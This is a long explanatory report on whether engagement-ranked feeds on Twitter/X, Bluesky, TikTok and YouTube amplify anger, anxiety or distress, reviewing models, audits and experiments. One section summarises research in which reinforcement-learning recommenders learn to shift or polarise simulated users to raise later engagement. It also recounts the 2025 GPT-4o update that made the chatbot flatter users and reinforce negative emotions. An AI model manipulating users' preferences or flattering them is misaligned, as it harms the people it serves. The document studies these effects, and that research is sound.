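### What the mathematical models prove

Computer scientists have studied loops like this with simplified models of users. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a system that repeatedly picks a few items from a pool. The user clicks on each with a probability that depends on how interested they are, and seeing the item then changes that interest. For example, clicking on an item might increase the user's interest in it, and ignoring it might reduce that interest. The paper calls the loop degenerate if the user's interests move away from where they began without limit.

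The paper proves mathematically that this happens under certain conditions on how interests change. Its comparison of ranking methods comes from simulations. In those, a system with perfect information about the user's interests that always showed the best matches degenerated fastest, so better prediction can make a loop worse. Random exploration and adding new items to the pool both slowed the process.

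The proof depends on assumptions about how clicks affect a user's interest. Interest can grow without limit if clicking on one war report makes the next more appealing, but the result doesn't apply if the click satisfies the user's curiosity and interest falls. The model also has no variable for mood, so it would describe a growing obsession with chess in the same way as a growing fear of war.

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied a common type of recommender that represents each user and item as a list of numbers and recommends items whose numbers match the user's. They assumed that users gradually drift towards what they see, and that the system then retrains on their new behaviour. They derived conditions under which this narrows a user's interests and checked the results in simulations. They also tested remedies on data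 from a large video service, and found that showing less potentially objectionable content could increase engagement by up to 2 per cent. This suggests that a company can sometimes show less of such material without losing engagement, although the users' drift remained an assumption.

In both models, a click reveals what the user wants at that moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their user has an impulsive side that may carry on to the next item and a reflective side that considers whether doing so is worth the time. The company's sole aim in the model is to make the user happy, but it can see only how long the user stays.

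Suppose the woman spends forty minutes one evening on videos she is glad to have watched, and forty minutes another evening on clips she couldn't stop watching. To the company, the two evenings look equally successful. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some changes to the content raise both engagement and the user's wellbeing, while others raise engagement and lower wellbeing. A company that looks only at engagement can't tell which kind of change it is making, and it may keep improving its figures until the user decides, on reflection, that the app isn't worth opening and suddenly quits.

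This fits doomscrolling better than a model of growing interest does. But the paper proves results about a hypothetical user and has no data on real ones. It shows that time spent can mislead a well-meaning company, but not how often this happens.

### Could a system gain by changing its users?

In all these models, the system changes people only as a side effect of picking the item with the best predicted response now. Some AI safety researchers worry about systems that companies train to maximise engagement over weeks or months, because such a system could get a higher reward by changing its users.

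Suppose a calm post would hold the woman's attention for three minutes tonight. An alarming one would hold it for two, but would make her check the app for two extra minutes tomorrow. A system that counts only tonight's viewing would choose the calm post, but a system that counts both days would choose the alarming post, which gets four minutes in total. Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to increase a total reward, could find that strategy without anyone programming the system to frighten her.

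Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a system can learn to change its users even when it appears to optimize only for immediate results. They built small test environments, including a toy content recommender, and added a second layer of training that adjusted how the system learned. The two-layer systems sometimes improved their results by changing the simulated users. A company that tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one that brings back the most people might create a similar incentive, even if each version predicts only the next click.

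In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a recommender trained for long-term engagement. It learned to move simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Penalising it for preference changes that would not have happened anyway reduced this behaviour while keeping much of the engagement.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (first released in 2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh analysed the same incentive with causal diagrams and then simulated a feed of political posts. Their system learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more predictably to later recommendations.

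These results show that the incentive can exist and that ordinary learning methods can find it. They don't show that real people are as easy to influence as the simulated users, because the researchers wrote the rules for how those users changed. Companies do use this kind of training. In 2019, Google researchers reported live experiments with a reinforcement-learning recommender on YouTube. But no one has publicly shown that a deployed feed has learned to make its users more anxious, or to change them in any other way, because doing so improves its score later. Proving it would require access to the system's training and a comparison with users it had no chance to influence.

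Such a system would move users towards whatever state produced the most engagement, which might not be fear. If frightened people tended to leave, calming them down would increase engagement. Milli and colleagues expected something like this on Twitter. They reasoned that companies keep the rankings that bring users back, so they predicted that the engagement-based feed would leave readers happier and less anxious. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anxiety.

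Training on users' approval has already gone wrong with a chatbot. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered and agreed with users too much. The model also validated their doubts and reinforced negative emotions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small-scale tests with users had looked good, though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. This case resembles Facebook's reaction weights more than a doom spiral, because the extra reward changed the model for everyone at once. A personal loop could conceivably form if someone keeps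 asking a chatbot for reassurance and each answer raises a new worry. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) proposes equations for a similar cycle of repeated questions but does not estimate any of their values from data.

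## Do engagement-ranked feeds show more alarming posts than chronological ones?

Engagement-ranked feeds usually show more angry posts than chronological ones, and probably a few more anxious ones, but there is little evidence that they show more alarming news. The best evidence comes from two experiments. One compared ranked and chronological tweets on Twitter in 2023, and the other assigned people to different feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users.

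### Twenty tweets per person

Milli and colleagues ran the Twitter study with 806 Americans in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them and covered the page so they couldn't read ahead. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. On average, about two of the ten tweets appeared in both sets. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets, mixed together in random order.

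For each tweet, they said how angry, anxious, sad or happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". This table shows how often they gave any answer above "not at all":

| Emotion | Author, chronological | Author, ranked | Reader, chronological | Reader, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18% | 26% | 15% | 20% |
| Anxiety | 23% | 28% | 20% | 22% |
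| Sadness | 17% | 21% | 17% | 19% |
| Happiness | 52% | 53% | 44% | 46% |

Ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD), anxiety (0.23 SD) and sadness (0.22 SD) than tweets in the chronological feed, but not detectably more happiness. They also made readers feel more anger (by 0.27 SD), anxiety (0.12 SD), happiness (0.12 SD) and sadness (0.09 SD). The standard deviations measure how much participants' average answers varied for the chronological feed.

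The effect on readers' anxiety was small. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed had about one more tweet in every 50 that made the reader at all anxious, and the share that made readers extremely anxious was 2 per cent rather than 1.5. If the rest of the feed resembled the first ten tweets, someone who read 200 a day would see about four more that made them anxious, including one that made them extremely anxious. That might not matter to most people, but the study can't show how the effect adds up over an evening, because participants reported their feelings about each tweet separately.

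Among political tweets, 62 per cent of ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of chronological ones, a difference of 0.75 SD, but the ranked ones made readers no more anxious. Both feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the ranked feed's extra anxiety probably came from tweets about other subjects. Participants were told to count social issues as political, and many would presumably have counted a report about a war as political too. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that Twitter's ranking picked out the most frightening news.

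Tweets that express anxiety, such as a nervous one about a driving test, also don't necessarily alarm readers, while a news agency's report of a missile strike may frighten people without expressing any anxiety. News organisations appeared much less often in the ranked timelines than in the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues counted 532 tweets from Reuters in the chronological timelines but only 14 in the ranked ones. Tweets from the New York Times fell from 529 to 135, while those from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, rose from 151 to 1,387. So Twitter's ranking may have shown people fewer alarming news reports while showing them more anxious tweets.

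Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, saying they wanted to see tweets like 65 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent of the chronological ones. But they rejected 22 per cent of the ranked political tweets, compared with 16 per cent of the chronological ones, so for politics the ranking matched their stated preferences less well than chronological order did.

The results held up when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweet authors' emotions in place of the participants. But the participants were younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to read and rate every tweet, whereas ordinary users can skip upsetting ones.

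### An election on Bluesky

William Brady and colleagues published a longer experiment in Nature in 2026. They built the feeds themselves, so they knew how the ranking worked and could assign people to them at random. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, 2,000 Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans used one of three feeds (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was reverse-chronological, and the third limited the influence of extreme users. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed the participants every week.

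The engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. It contained 57.3 per cent more political posts after the election, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had a similar mix, ranking would have raised the share of political posts from about one in four to almost two in five.

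A general surge of anger after the vote can't fully explain the wider gap, because it would have reached the chronological feeds too. Outraged posts may have attracted a larger share of likes and replies after the election, which would have moved them up in the engagement-ranked feeds.

Participants with the engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic, moral or emotional posts. According to Brady, a small group produces most of this material and most of the responses to it, and the ranking then spreads it to everyone else.

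This complicates the idea of a personal doom spiral. A feed can show much angrier posts without its user encouraging it, because the ranking also depends on how other people respond. The woman with the phone might see more war clips because thousands of strangers commented on them, even if she had scrolled past every one. However, the participants may have responded to outraged posts by looking at them for longer, without liking or sharing them.

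People with the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four related studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Engagement ranking in these studies also filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts. Participants came to overestimate how normal such posts were, which made them more willing to write their own. The Bluesky users did not post differently, so the intentions people report in a simulation may not reliably predict what they do.

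Neither Northwestern University nor Kellogg Insight reports a result for fear or anxiety. Moral outrage is anger at something the reader thinks is wrong, and a post can provoke it without making anyone feel threatened. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that engagement ranking amplifies outrage, but only indirect evidence about alarm. It also took place on a left-leaning network during two unusually tense months.

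### What other audits found

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), a French team, audited Twitter at about the same time as Milli and colleagues. For *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, they recorded what volunteers saw on their computers and compared it with everything posted by the accounts those volunteers followed. Toxic tweets, meaning those with insults, threats or obscenities, were 48.7 per cent more common in what the volunteers saw. Only about 2.2 per cent of the tweets by followed accounts were toxic, so the difference was roughly one tweet in a hundred. Negative tweets were 5.8 per cent more common and neutral ones 8.7 per cent less common. Positive tweets were 2 per cent more common, which could have been chance.

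X's "For You" feed still favoured hostile posts in November 2024, after Musk had changed much else about the platform. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 artificial accounts for 24 days. An AI model controlled each account according to a fixed personality and political outlook, choosing which posts to like and which authors to follow. Every account used both the ranked feed and X's chronological "Following" feed:

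| Kind of post | Share of the chronological feed | Relative increase in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 39.2% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 32.3% |
| Political | 38.0% | 14.2% |

Political posts had the smallest percentage increase but the largest absolute one, at about five more per hundred posts. The ranked feed showed 39.2 per cent more toxic posts on average, which added fewer than two per hundred. Left-leaning accounts saw 80.3 per cent more toxic posts, while right-leaning accounts saw no clear increase. None of the categories measured fear, although some of the polarising posts described one group as a threat to another.

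Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports on a study of real users, in which X's "For You" feed tended to favour posts that clashed with what people said they valued. The study had 715 participants, all American, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that the accounts they had chosen to follow did reflect their values, which suggests that the mismatch came from the ranking. People often reply to posts that annoy them, and X's software counts a reply as engagement.

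*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) had different results from Milli's audit. Its 243 participants used only Twitter's ranked feed for one week and only the chronological feed for another. The ranked feed contained less news, but of higher quality, and there was little sign that ranking amplified political content or hate speech. The sample was much smaller than Milli's, and participants used the site normally, so the difference may be due to chance, when the studies were run, or their methods.

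The findings are more consistent for news organisations. Milli and colleagues found that ranking pushed news organisations' posts down. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, found the same. Nature Asia summarises its results as more posts from activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. Someone who switches to a ranked feed may therefore see less reporting about a war and more activists' posts about it, and whether that is more alarming depends on the reader.

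### Is a chronological feed a fair comparison?

A chronological feed is a useful baseline because it is easy to understand and some platforms offer one. But it can be heavily biased towards accounts that post often. Bouchaud and colleagues found that the most active tenth of the accounts a participant followed wrote more than half of the tweets.

Suppose the woman with the phone follows a news agency that posts 60 times a day and 40 friends who each post once. Twenty of the agency's posts and two of her friends' are about the war, so 22 per cent of her chronological feed is war news. If a ranked feed lowers that to 15 per cent, it has cut the share of war news by about a third compared with the chronological feed. But a feed that gave each account one place a day would contain only about 6 per cent war news, and the ranked feed has more than double that share. A claim about amplification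 therefore means little unless it states which feed is the baseline.

Chronological feeds also favour whatever has just happened. In Milli and colleagues' data, the typical tweet was an hour and a half old in the chronological feed and 15 hours old in the ranked one. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on when it is made. In the first hour after a missile strike, the chronological feed could well be more frightening than the ranked one. By the next afternoon, it may mostly show posts about other subjects, while the ranked feed still shows the strike. Bouchaud and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing what people saw over two weeks with everything that the accounts they followed had posted in that time.

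Most ranked feeds also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. These made up about 37 per cent of the tweets that Bouchaud's volunteers saw. Bouchaud and colleagues left them out of their amplification figures because there was no obvious baseline for them. Morosini and colleagues included them, so their results fairly describe what changes when someone switches feeds, but don't separate the effect of reordering posts from the effect of adding new ones.

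Ranking can also affect the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed started following more right-leaning accounts. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology notes that they kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. People may also write angrier posts because ranking rewards such posts, which then appear in both kinds of feed. Comparing the two feeds could therefore underestimate the total effect of ranking.

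Another objection is that a ranked feed may just reflect what its users like. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court (2025)* describes this as a common criticism of audits that use artificial accounts, since researchers who ignore users' behaviour can't tell whether the software or its users favour a kind of content. This is a serious problem for showing that a platform is politically biased. It is less serious for the doom spiral, in which the software is supposed to respond to the user's behaviour, so the woman's feed could harm her even if it reflected her habits perfectly.

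The order of posts can matter as well as their number. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top half of the list to the bottom half cut the odds that people would choose to read more about it by about 40 per cent, yet they rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choice. A ranking could therefore draw more attention to alarming posts just by moving them up. However, Milli and colleagues compared higher and lower positions within the first ten tweets and found no significant difference in emotion.

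### Why one snapshot can't show a spiral

Ranked tweets in Milli's study were about a fifth more likely to express anxiety than chronological ones. The study compared the feeds at one moment, so it can't show whether that gap was growing, as it would in a spiral, or staying the same.

A single measurement of the gap isn't enough to determine the loop gain either. A gap of 20 per cent could arise with no loop at all, if the ranking favoured anxious tweets by 20 per cent for everybody and didn't adjust to the individual user. It could also develop over time from an initial preference of 10 per cent and a loop gain of 0.5, since 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20.

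Some of the studies did run longer. In Milli's study, 447 people took part more than once, and 169 of them took part four times in 17 days. But the main analysis averaged each person's answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone's feed came to contain more anxious posts over time. Morosini's accounts used X for more than three weeks but, like the TikTok test accounts, they couldn't become more anxious.

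The increase on Bluesky, from 37 to nearly 80 per cent, is not clear evidence of a spiral, because an election took place in between and the participants' own likes and shares did not significantly change. To detect a personal spiral, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and measure whether their reactions to alarming posts changed what they saw next. They would also need a comparison group whose feeds did not adapt to their reactions, because a worsening war could make everyone's feed more alarming.

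### Why there is more evidence about anger than fear

Ranking seems to amplify anger more than anxiety. In Milli's study, expressed anger increased twice as much as expressed anxiety, and more than four times as much among political tweets. One possible reason is that angry people tend to reply, and Twitter's ranking gave replies a lot of weight, while frightened people may just keep reading.

Researchers have also studied anger more than alarm, mainly because they were interested in politics. In the largest experiment of this kind, Twitter kept about two million users on a chronological feed, and researchers used the results to study which politicians and news sources benefited from ranking. The available tools are another reason. Bouchaud's and Morosini's teams both used Detoxify, a free program that recognises insults, threats and obscenities. It would be of little use for finding alarming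 news, because a report of a radiation leak need not contain any of these.

A few studies deal more directly with fear. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics (2026)* reports that X gave anxious posts about privacy risks more visibility than calm technical explanations. This fits the doom spiral idea, but it concerns one topic in one community of creators. Visibility also depends on what people choose to share, so the finding is weak evidence about ranking in general.

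Shin and Chaudhary (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, had an AI model sort 97,234 TikTok videos about food by whether they tried to frighten viewers, for example by calling an ordinary ingredient poison. The frightening videos had 62 per cent fewer views than the others, but people shared them about twice as often per view and kept commenting on them for longer. A day after posting, the frightening videos had received 45 per cent of their comments, compared with 51 per cent for the other videos.

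These results are evidence against the idea that TikTok shows anything frightening to as many people as possible. But the researchers had no chronological feed to compare with TikTok's. They also didn't know how many followers each creator had, so the frightening videos may have had fewer views because smaller accounts posted them. Nor do total view counts show who watched, so TikTok could show a food scare to fewer people overall but repeatedly to those who worry most about what they eat.

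## Do recommendations grow more alarming the longer someone watches?

Recommendations can quickly fill up with a subject that someone keeps watching, but there is little good evidence that the videos on that subject then become steadily more alarming. People use "rabbit hole" for both narrowing, where more of the items cover the same topic, and escalation, where the items grow more intense.

Suppose that on Monday, 5 of every 50 clips in the woman's feed are about the war, and by Friday 20 are. If Friday's war clips are much like Monday's, her feed has narrowed. If there are still only 5 on Friday, but they show wounded people instead of maps, it has escalated. An average alarm score for the whole feed doesn't distinguish narrowing from escalation. If a war clip scores 6 out of 10 for alarm and every other clip scores 1, narrowing alone doubles the average from 1.5 to 3, although no clip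 is more frightening than before.

Narrowing also makes people more likely to see rare, extreme items. Suppose one sad video in 50 expresses suicidal thoughts, and that this share stays constant. Someone who sees 5 sad videos in an hour has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one that does, and someone who sees 60 has a 70 per cent chance. So a test account reaching a disturbing video within an hour isn't enough to show escalation.

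### How TikTok responds to signs of distress

Jamie and colleagues found that their TikTok accounts filled up with mental-health videos when the accounts kept watching them. They also tested whether the way a user first searches for the subject matters. On 1 January 2026, they used half of their 30 accounts to search for phrases that expressed distress and the other half to search for help or advice. Each account watched 14 of the results and never searched again.

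For a week the accounts then scrolled through 40 recommendations a day. Besides the accounts that lingered on mental-health videos and those that skipped them, a third group gave every video about seven seconds. An AI model picked out the mental-health videos and later labelled them as potentially supportive or potentially harmful. The table gives both kinds of result as a share of all the videos each group saw, including the search results:

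| Behaviour after the search | First search | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | Distress | 45% | 27% |
| Kept watching them | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Watched everything briefly | Distress | 20% | 19% |
| Watched everything briefly | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Skipped them | Distress | 13% | 12% |
| Skipped them | Help | 11% | 9% |

Among the accounts that kept watching, the first search didn't affect how many mental-health videos they saw, but it did affect the mix. Those that had asked for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more harmful ones. Still, nearly every daily session on every type of account included at least one harmful video.

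"Potentially harmful" is a broad label here. The largest groups were videos that dismissed real distress with relentless positivity and videos that encouraged people to diagnose themselves. Videos about suicide or self-harm were slightly less common.

The paper also gives a much higher harmful share for the accounts that kept watching, 42 per cent of recommended videos, but an average of only 22.5 per cent once search results are included. These figures can't both be right, because search results were only about 14 of the 294 videos each account saw, and leaving them out could not nearly double the share. The lower figure also fits the other results better, since almost none of the videos could have been supportive if 42 per cent had been harmful.

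Even the lower figure depends on an unreliable AI classifier. In a check of 100 videos, it flagged every video that a human judge considered relevant to mental health, but more than a third of the videos it flagged were about something else. The true shares are therefore probably lower than those in the table. Comparisons between the groups should be more reliable, because the same classifier labelled the videos in every group.

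This audit mainly measured narrowing, and the researchers didn't score how disturbing each video was. Harmful videos did become more common over the week on the accounts that kept watching, especially those that had started with distress, but so did supportive ones. Harmful videos made up about half of the mental-health videos on the accounts that kept watching, and nearly nine-tenths on the other accounts. If watching had made the videos darker, we might expect the accounts that kept watching to have the larger share. With so many labelling errors, the difference may mean little, but it isn't a sign of escalation.

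### Amnesty International's tests

For *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International set up 40 automated TikTok accounts in the United States and Kenya, registered them as belonging to 13-year-olds, and analysed the 31 that lasted. Each ran for about an hour a day over ten days and rewatched any video whose description contained certain words. On the American accounts programmed to rewatch only mental health videos, these videos peaked at 40 to 55 per cent of the feed between the fifth and eighth days.

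Reviewers judged 17 per cent of sampled videos from the first day to be potentially harmful, and 44 per cent of those from the tenth. This increase does not necessarily show escalation, because almost half of the potentially harmful videos showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. About 4 per cent of the whole sample glamorised, trivialised or encouraged self-harm or suicide, or mentioned plans for it. The sample came from only four accounts, so the increase might have been quite different on others.

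One group of accounts came close to directly testing whether rewatching darker videos leads TikTok to recommend more of them. These accounts began by rewatching any mental-health video, then switched halfway through to rewatching only those with words that Amnesty International had linked to the darkest material. After the switch, mental-health videos became less common on the American accounts. Very few recommendations contained the darker words either before or after the switch, so the accounts had little left to rewatch. The share of mental-health videos was steadier on the two Kenyan accounts that remained. However, some of the most extreme posts had no description or hashtags, so the accounts could not have recognised them.

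The follow-up in France, Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), found faster changes. A researcher ran three accounts by hand and watched a video twice if it was about sadness or mental health. Within 20 minutes, almost everything in the three feeds was about mental health, and up to half of it was sad or depressive. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours.

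On one of these accounts, suicidal videos increased rapidly in the third and fourth hours. Its feed had already narrowed to mental health by then, so the narrowing can't easily explain the increase. This is the strongest sign of escalation in any of these audits, but it comes from very few accounts, and the researcher who chose what to rewatch knew what the test was meant to detect.

Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University then copied parts of one account's viewing history onto new automated accounts. They collected about 200 recommendations for each account without watching any of them, so the feed couldn't keep adapting. When sad videos that the original account had rewatched made up 4.9 per cent of the copied history, almost 13 per cent of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6 per cent, 16 per cent of the recommendations were sad. But the original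 account had skipped most other subjects, so sad videos were a much larger share of what it had chosen to watch than these percentages of its history suggest.

TikTok responded less strongly to self-harm videos than to sad ones. A system that pushed people towards ever more extreme material would do the reverse. Moderation may partly explain this, since TikTok's rules ban the promotion of suicide and self-harm, and the company may have removed some of the videos it would otherwise have recommended.

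TikTok rejected the French findings. A spokesperson said in Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds* that the researchers had designed the test to get the result they wanted, and that 95 per cent of what the automated accounts saw had nothing to do with self-harm. That figure covers only self-harm, so it doesn't rebut the finding about sad and depressive videos, which were much more common. If the other 5 per cent did concern self-harm, a 13-year-old who watched 200 videos would see ten about it.

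TikTok's more serious complaint is that the test ignored how real people use the app, because few teenagers rewatch every sad video and skip everything else. Sapiezynski also cautioned that the results might not apply to English-speaking countries, where TikTok may spend more on moderation.

TikTok had told Amnesty International in 2023 that it limits posts about subjects like misery and hopelessness, which may be fine occasionally but harmful in large numbers. Amnesty saw no sign of these limits in the three accounts run by hand.

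### What happens when an account has another interest

Recommendations narrowed much less when the test accounts rewatched videos on more than one topic. In the 2023 tests, some accounts rewatched videos about pets, travel and comedy as well as mental health. Mental-health videos made up less than 1 per cent of those shown to the American accounts in this group.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They had some accounts start by watching equal numbers of cooking videos and videos about flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or American politics. Cooking videos soon dominated those accounts' feeds, and the contested subjects almost disappeared.

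Other accounts began with only a contested subject, but also watched and liked any cooking videos that TikTok showed them. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each subject saw very different numbers of videos about it:

| Starting subject | Videos seen on that subject |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat-earth theories | 735 |
| American politics | 5,117 |

On the accounts that started with politics, the feed narrowed quickly and then levelled off. Political and cooking videos together rose after the first day to between 60 and 80 per cent of recommendations and, apart from two short dips, stayed there. Cooking made up about 25 per cent and never overtook politics. Pecher and colleagues found no drift towards one political side on accounts that watched only left-leaning or only right-leaning videos. Accounts that watched both got mostly left-leaning videos, and slightly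 more of them over time, though events in the United States in January 2026 might explain that.

This too is evidence about narrowing more than escalation, because the side a video takes is different from how extreme or frightening it is. It is still surprising that TikTok had almost stopped showing climate change videos to accounts that had watched 25 of them, since climate change frightens many people. Differences in popularity may explain some of the gap between subjects, but the researchers doubted that popularity explained all of it, since vaccine and political hashtags were both very widely used.

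### What real viewing histories show

Nearly 900 Americans gave The Washington Post their TikTok viewing histories, which covered 14.8 million videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025). For each video on a given topic, the journalists compared how many of the previous 50 videos and how many of the next 50 were on the same topic. They did this separately for videos people watched almost to the end and videos they skipped.

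On average, skipping 1.3 videos about cats or politics undid the effect of watching one. For mental health, it took 2.2 skips. If these averages applied to a user who finished one in three videos on each topic and skipped the rest, cat videos would become less common in their feed and mental-health videos slightly more common.

This evidence is useful because it comes from real people with mixed interests, but it can't fully separate TikTok's response from the users' own behaviour. Someone who finishes a video about depression might also search for the subject or like a related post, which would also bring more such videos. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the system works. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern, suggested that mental health might be hard to remove because people want to see it only some of the time.

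Some users described escalation. Ace Bannon, a 19-year-old in Utah, started with videos about autism because several friends were autistic, and later got one video after another of adults describing childhood trauma. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, stopped using TikTok for a while because videos about her symptoms made them worse. The analysis sorted videos by topic and didn't measure how dark they were, so we don't know how common such experiences are or whether more viewing caused the change in Bannon's feed.

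### How people reach extreme videos on YouTube

Much of the earlier worry about escalation was that YouTube's recommendations were leading ordinary viewers towards extremism. Studies of what people watched found little support for this. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) discusses research by Chen and colleagues, who found that subscriptions and links from other websites helped lead resentful users to extremist videos. In an earlier study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, people who watched extreme videos didn't watch more of them later in long sessions driven by recommendations.

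These records show what people clicked on, but not what YouTube offered them. A viewer may have ignored many increasingly extreme suggestions. To study the recommendations themselves, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined real viewing histories with automated accounts. The researchers chose 125 histories from a large panel of Americans, most of them from people whose news viewing leaned heavily to the far right.

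For each real person's viewing history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top suggestion beside the video, another chose a random suggestion from the same list, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

The accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and the videos didn't become noticeably more partisan as the accounts kept watching. The researchers concluded that viewing patterns mostly reflected people's own preferences. However, earlier recommendations may have influenced both those preferences and the videos the real people watched, so the test doesn't show what they would have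 watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

YouTube's recommendations also changed when an account's viewing changed. After accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions largely disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos. The homepage still showed a few when the test ended, 90 videos after the switch, and it changed more slowly for accounts with longer far-right histories. If war news worked the same way, the woman could undo some of the effect of a bad evening by watching something else, though her homepage might still show war clips the next day.

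The results apply to YouTube on desktop computers after 2019, when the company changed its system to reduce recommendations of borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the politics of its channel. If a channel's videos had become more frightening while its politics stayed the same, the scores would not have shown it.

### Why scripted accounts and real people get different results

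Several audits found that YouTube showed more extreme videos to accounts that kept following its recommendations, but studies of real viewers found that recommendations weren't the main reason people watched such videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this the amplification paradox and use a simulation to show how both results could be true.

The simulated platform has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, ranging from the far left to the far right. It recommends videos that similar users have watched, a method called collaborative filtering. The extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and very little to everyone else.

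When simulated users chose at random from their recommendations, as a simple scripted account might, the system showed them more and more extreme videos. For those who began with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 per cent to 17 per cent over 20 rounds. When users chose according to their own tastes, most ignored the extreme videos, and the system learned to recommend fewer. On average, users watched less extreme material than they would have by picking from the whole catalogue without recommendations.

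The simulation shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it is what happened on YouTube. The explanation also depends on extreme videos being niche. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same could happen with a harmless niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry. News of a major war isn't niche, so most users wouldn't necessarily ignore it. People's tastes stay the same in the simulation, whereas a doom spiral requires anxiety to change what they choose.

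The paradox is also about average users. Someone with severe depression may want to watch sad videos much more often than most people. An account that lingers on every sad video could imitate a typical teenager poorly but that person reasonably well. Both kinds of evidence can therefore be right, and the people most at risk may be too few to affect the average.

The TikTok tests are sock-puppet audits, in which researchers run artificial accounts with scripted behaviour and record what is recommended to them. Their great strength is that researchers can control what each account does. Jamie's team could give two accounts the same habits and change only the first search, which is impossible with real people. Researchers can also run these audits without exposing a depressed teenager to harmful videos or getting the company's permission to see its code.

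Scripted accounts can't become anxious or close the app because they have seen enough, which is the main weakness of these tests for studying a doom spiral. Most of the tests also used new accounts for two weeks or less, so they provide little evidence about a feed that has adapted to someone for years. TikTok can also disrupt a test by disabling accounts, as it did with nine of Amnesty's 20 Kenyan accounts. Jamie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mosnar and colleagues, which reported that findings from TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date.

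### Do these results apply to frightening news?

None of the audits described so far followed news of a war, a disaster or a crime. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) comes closer. It started with short videos about the dispute in the South China Sea and Taiwan's presidential election, then followed YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next. It labelled each video joyful, sad, angry, fearful or neutral. Joyful videos became more common from the first recommendation onwards, and angry and neutral ones less common.

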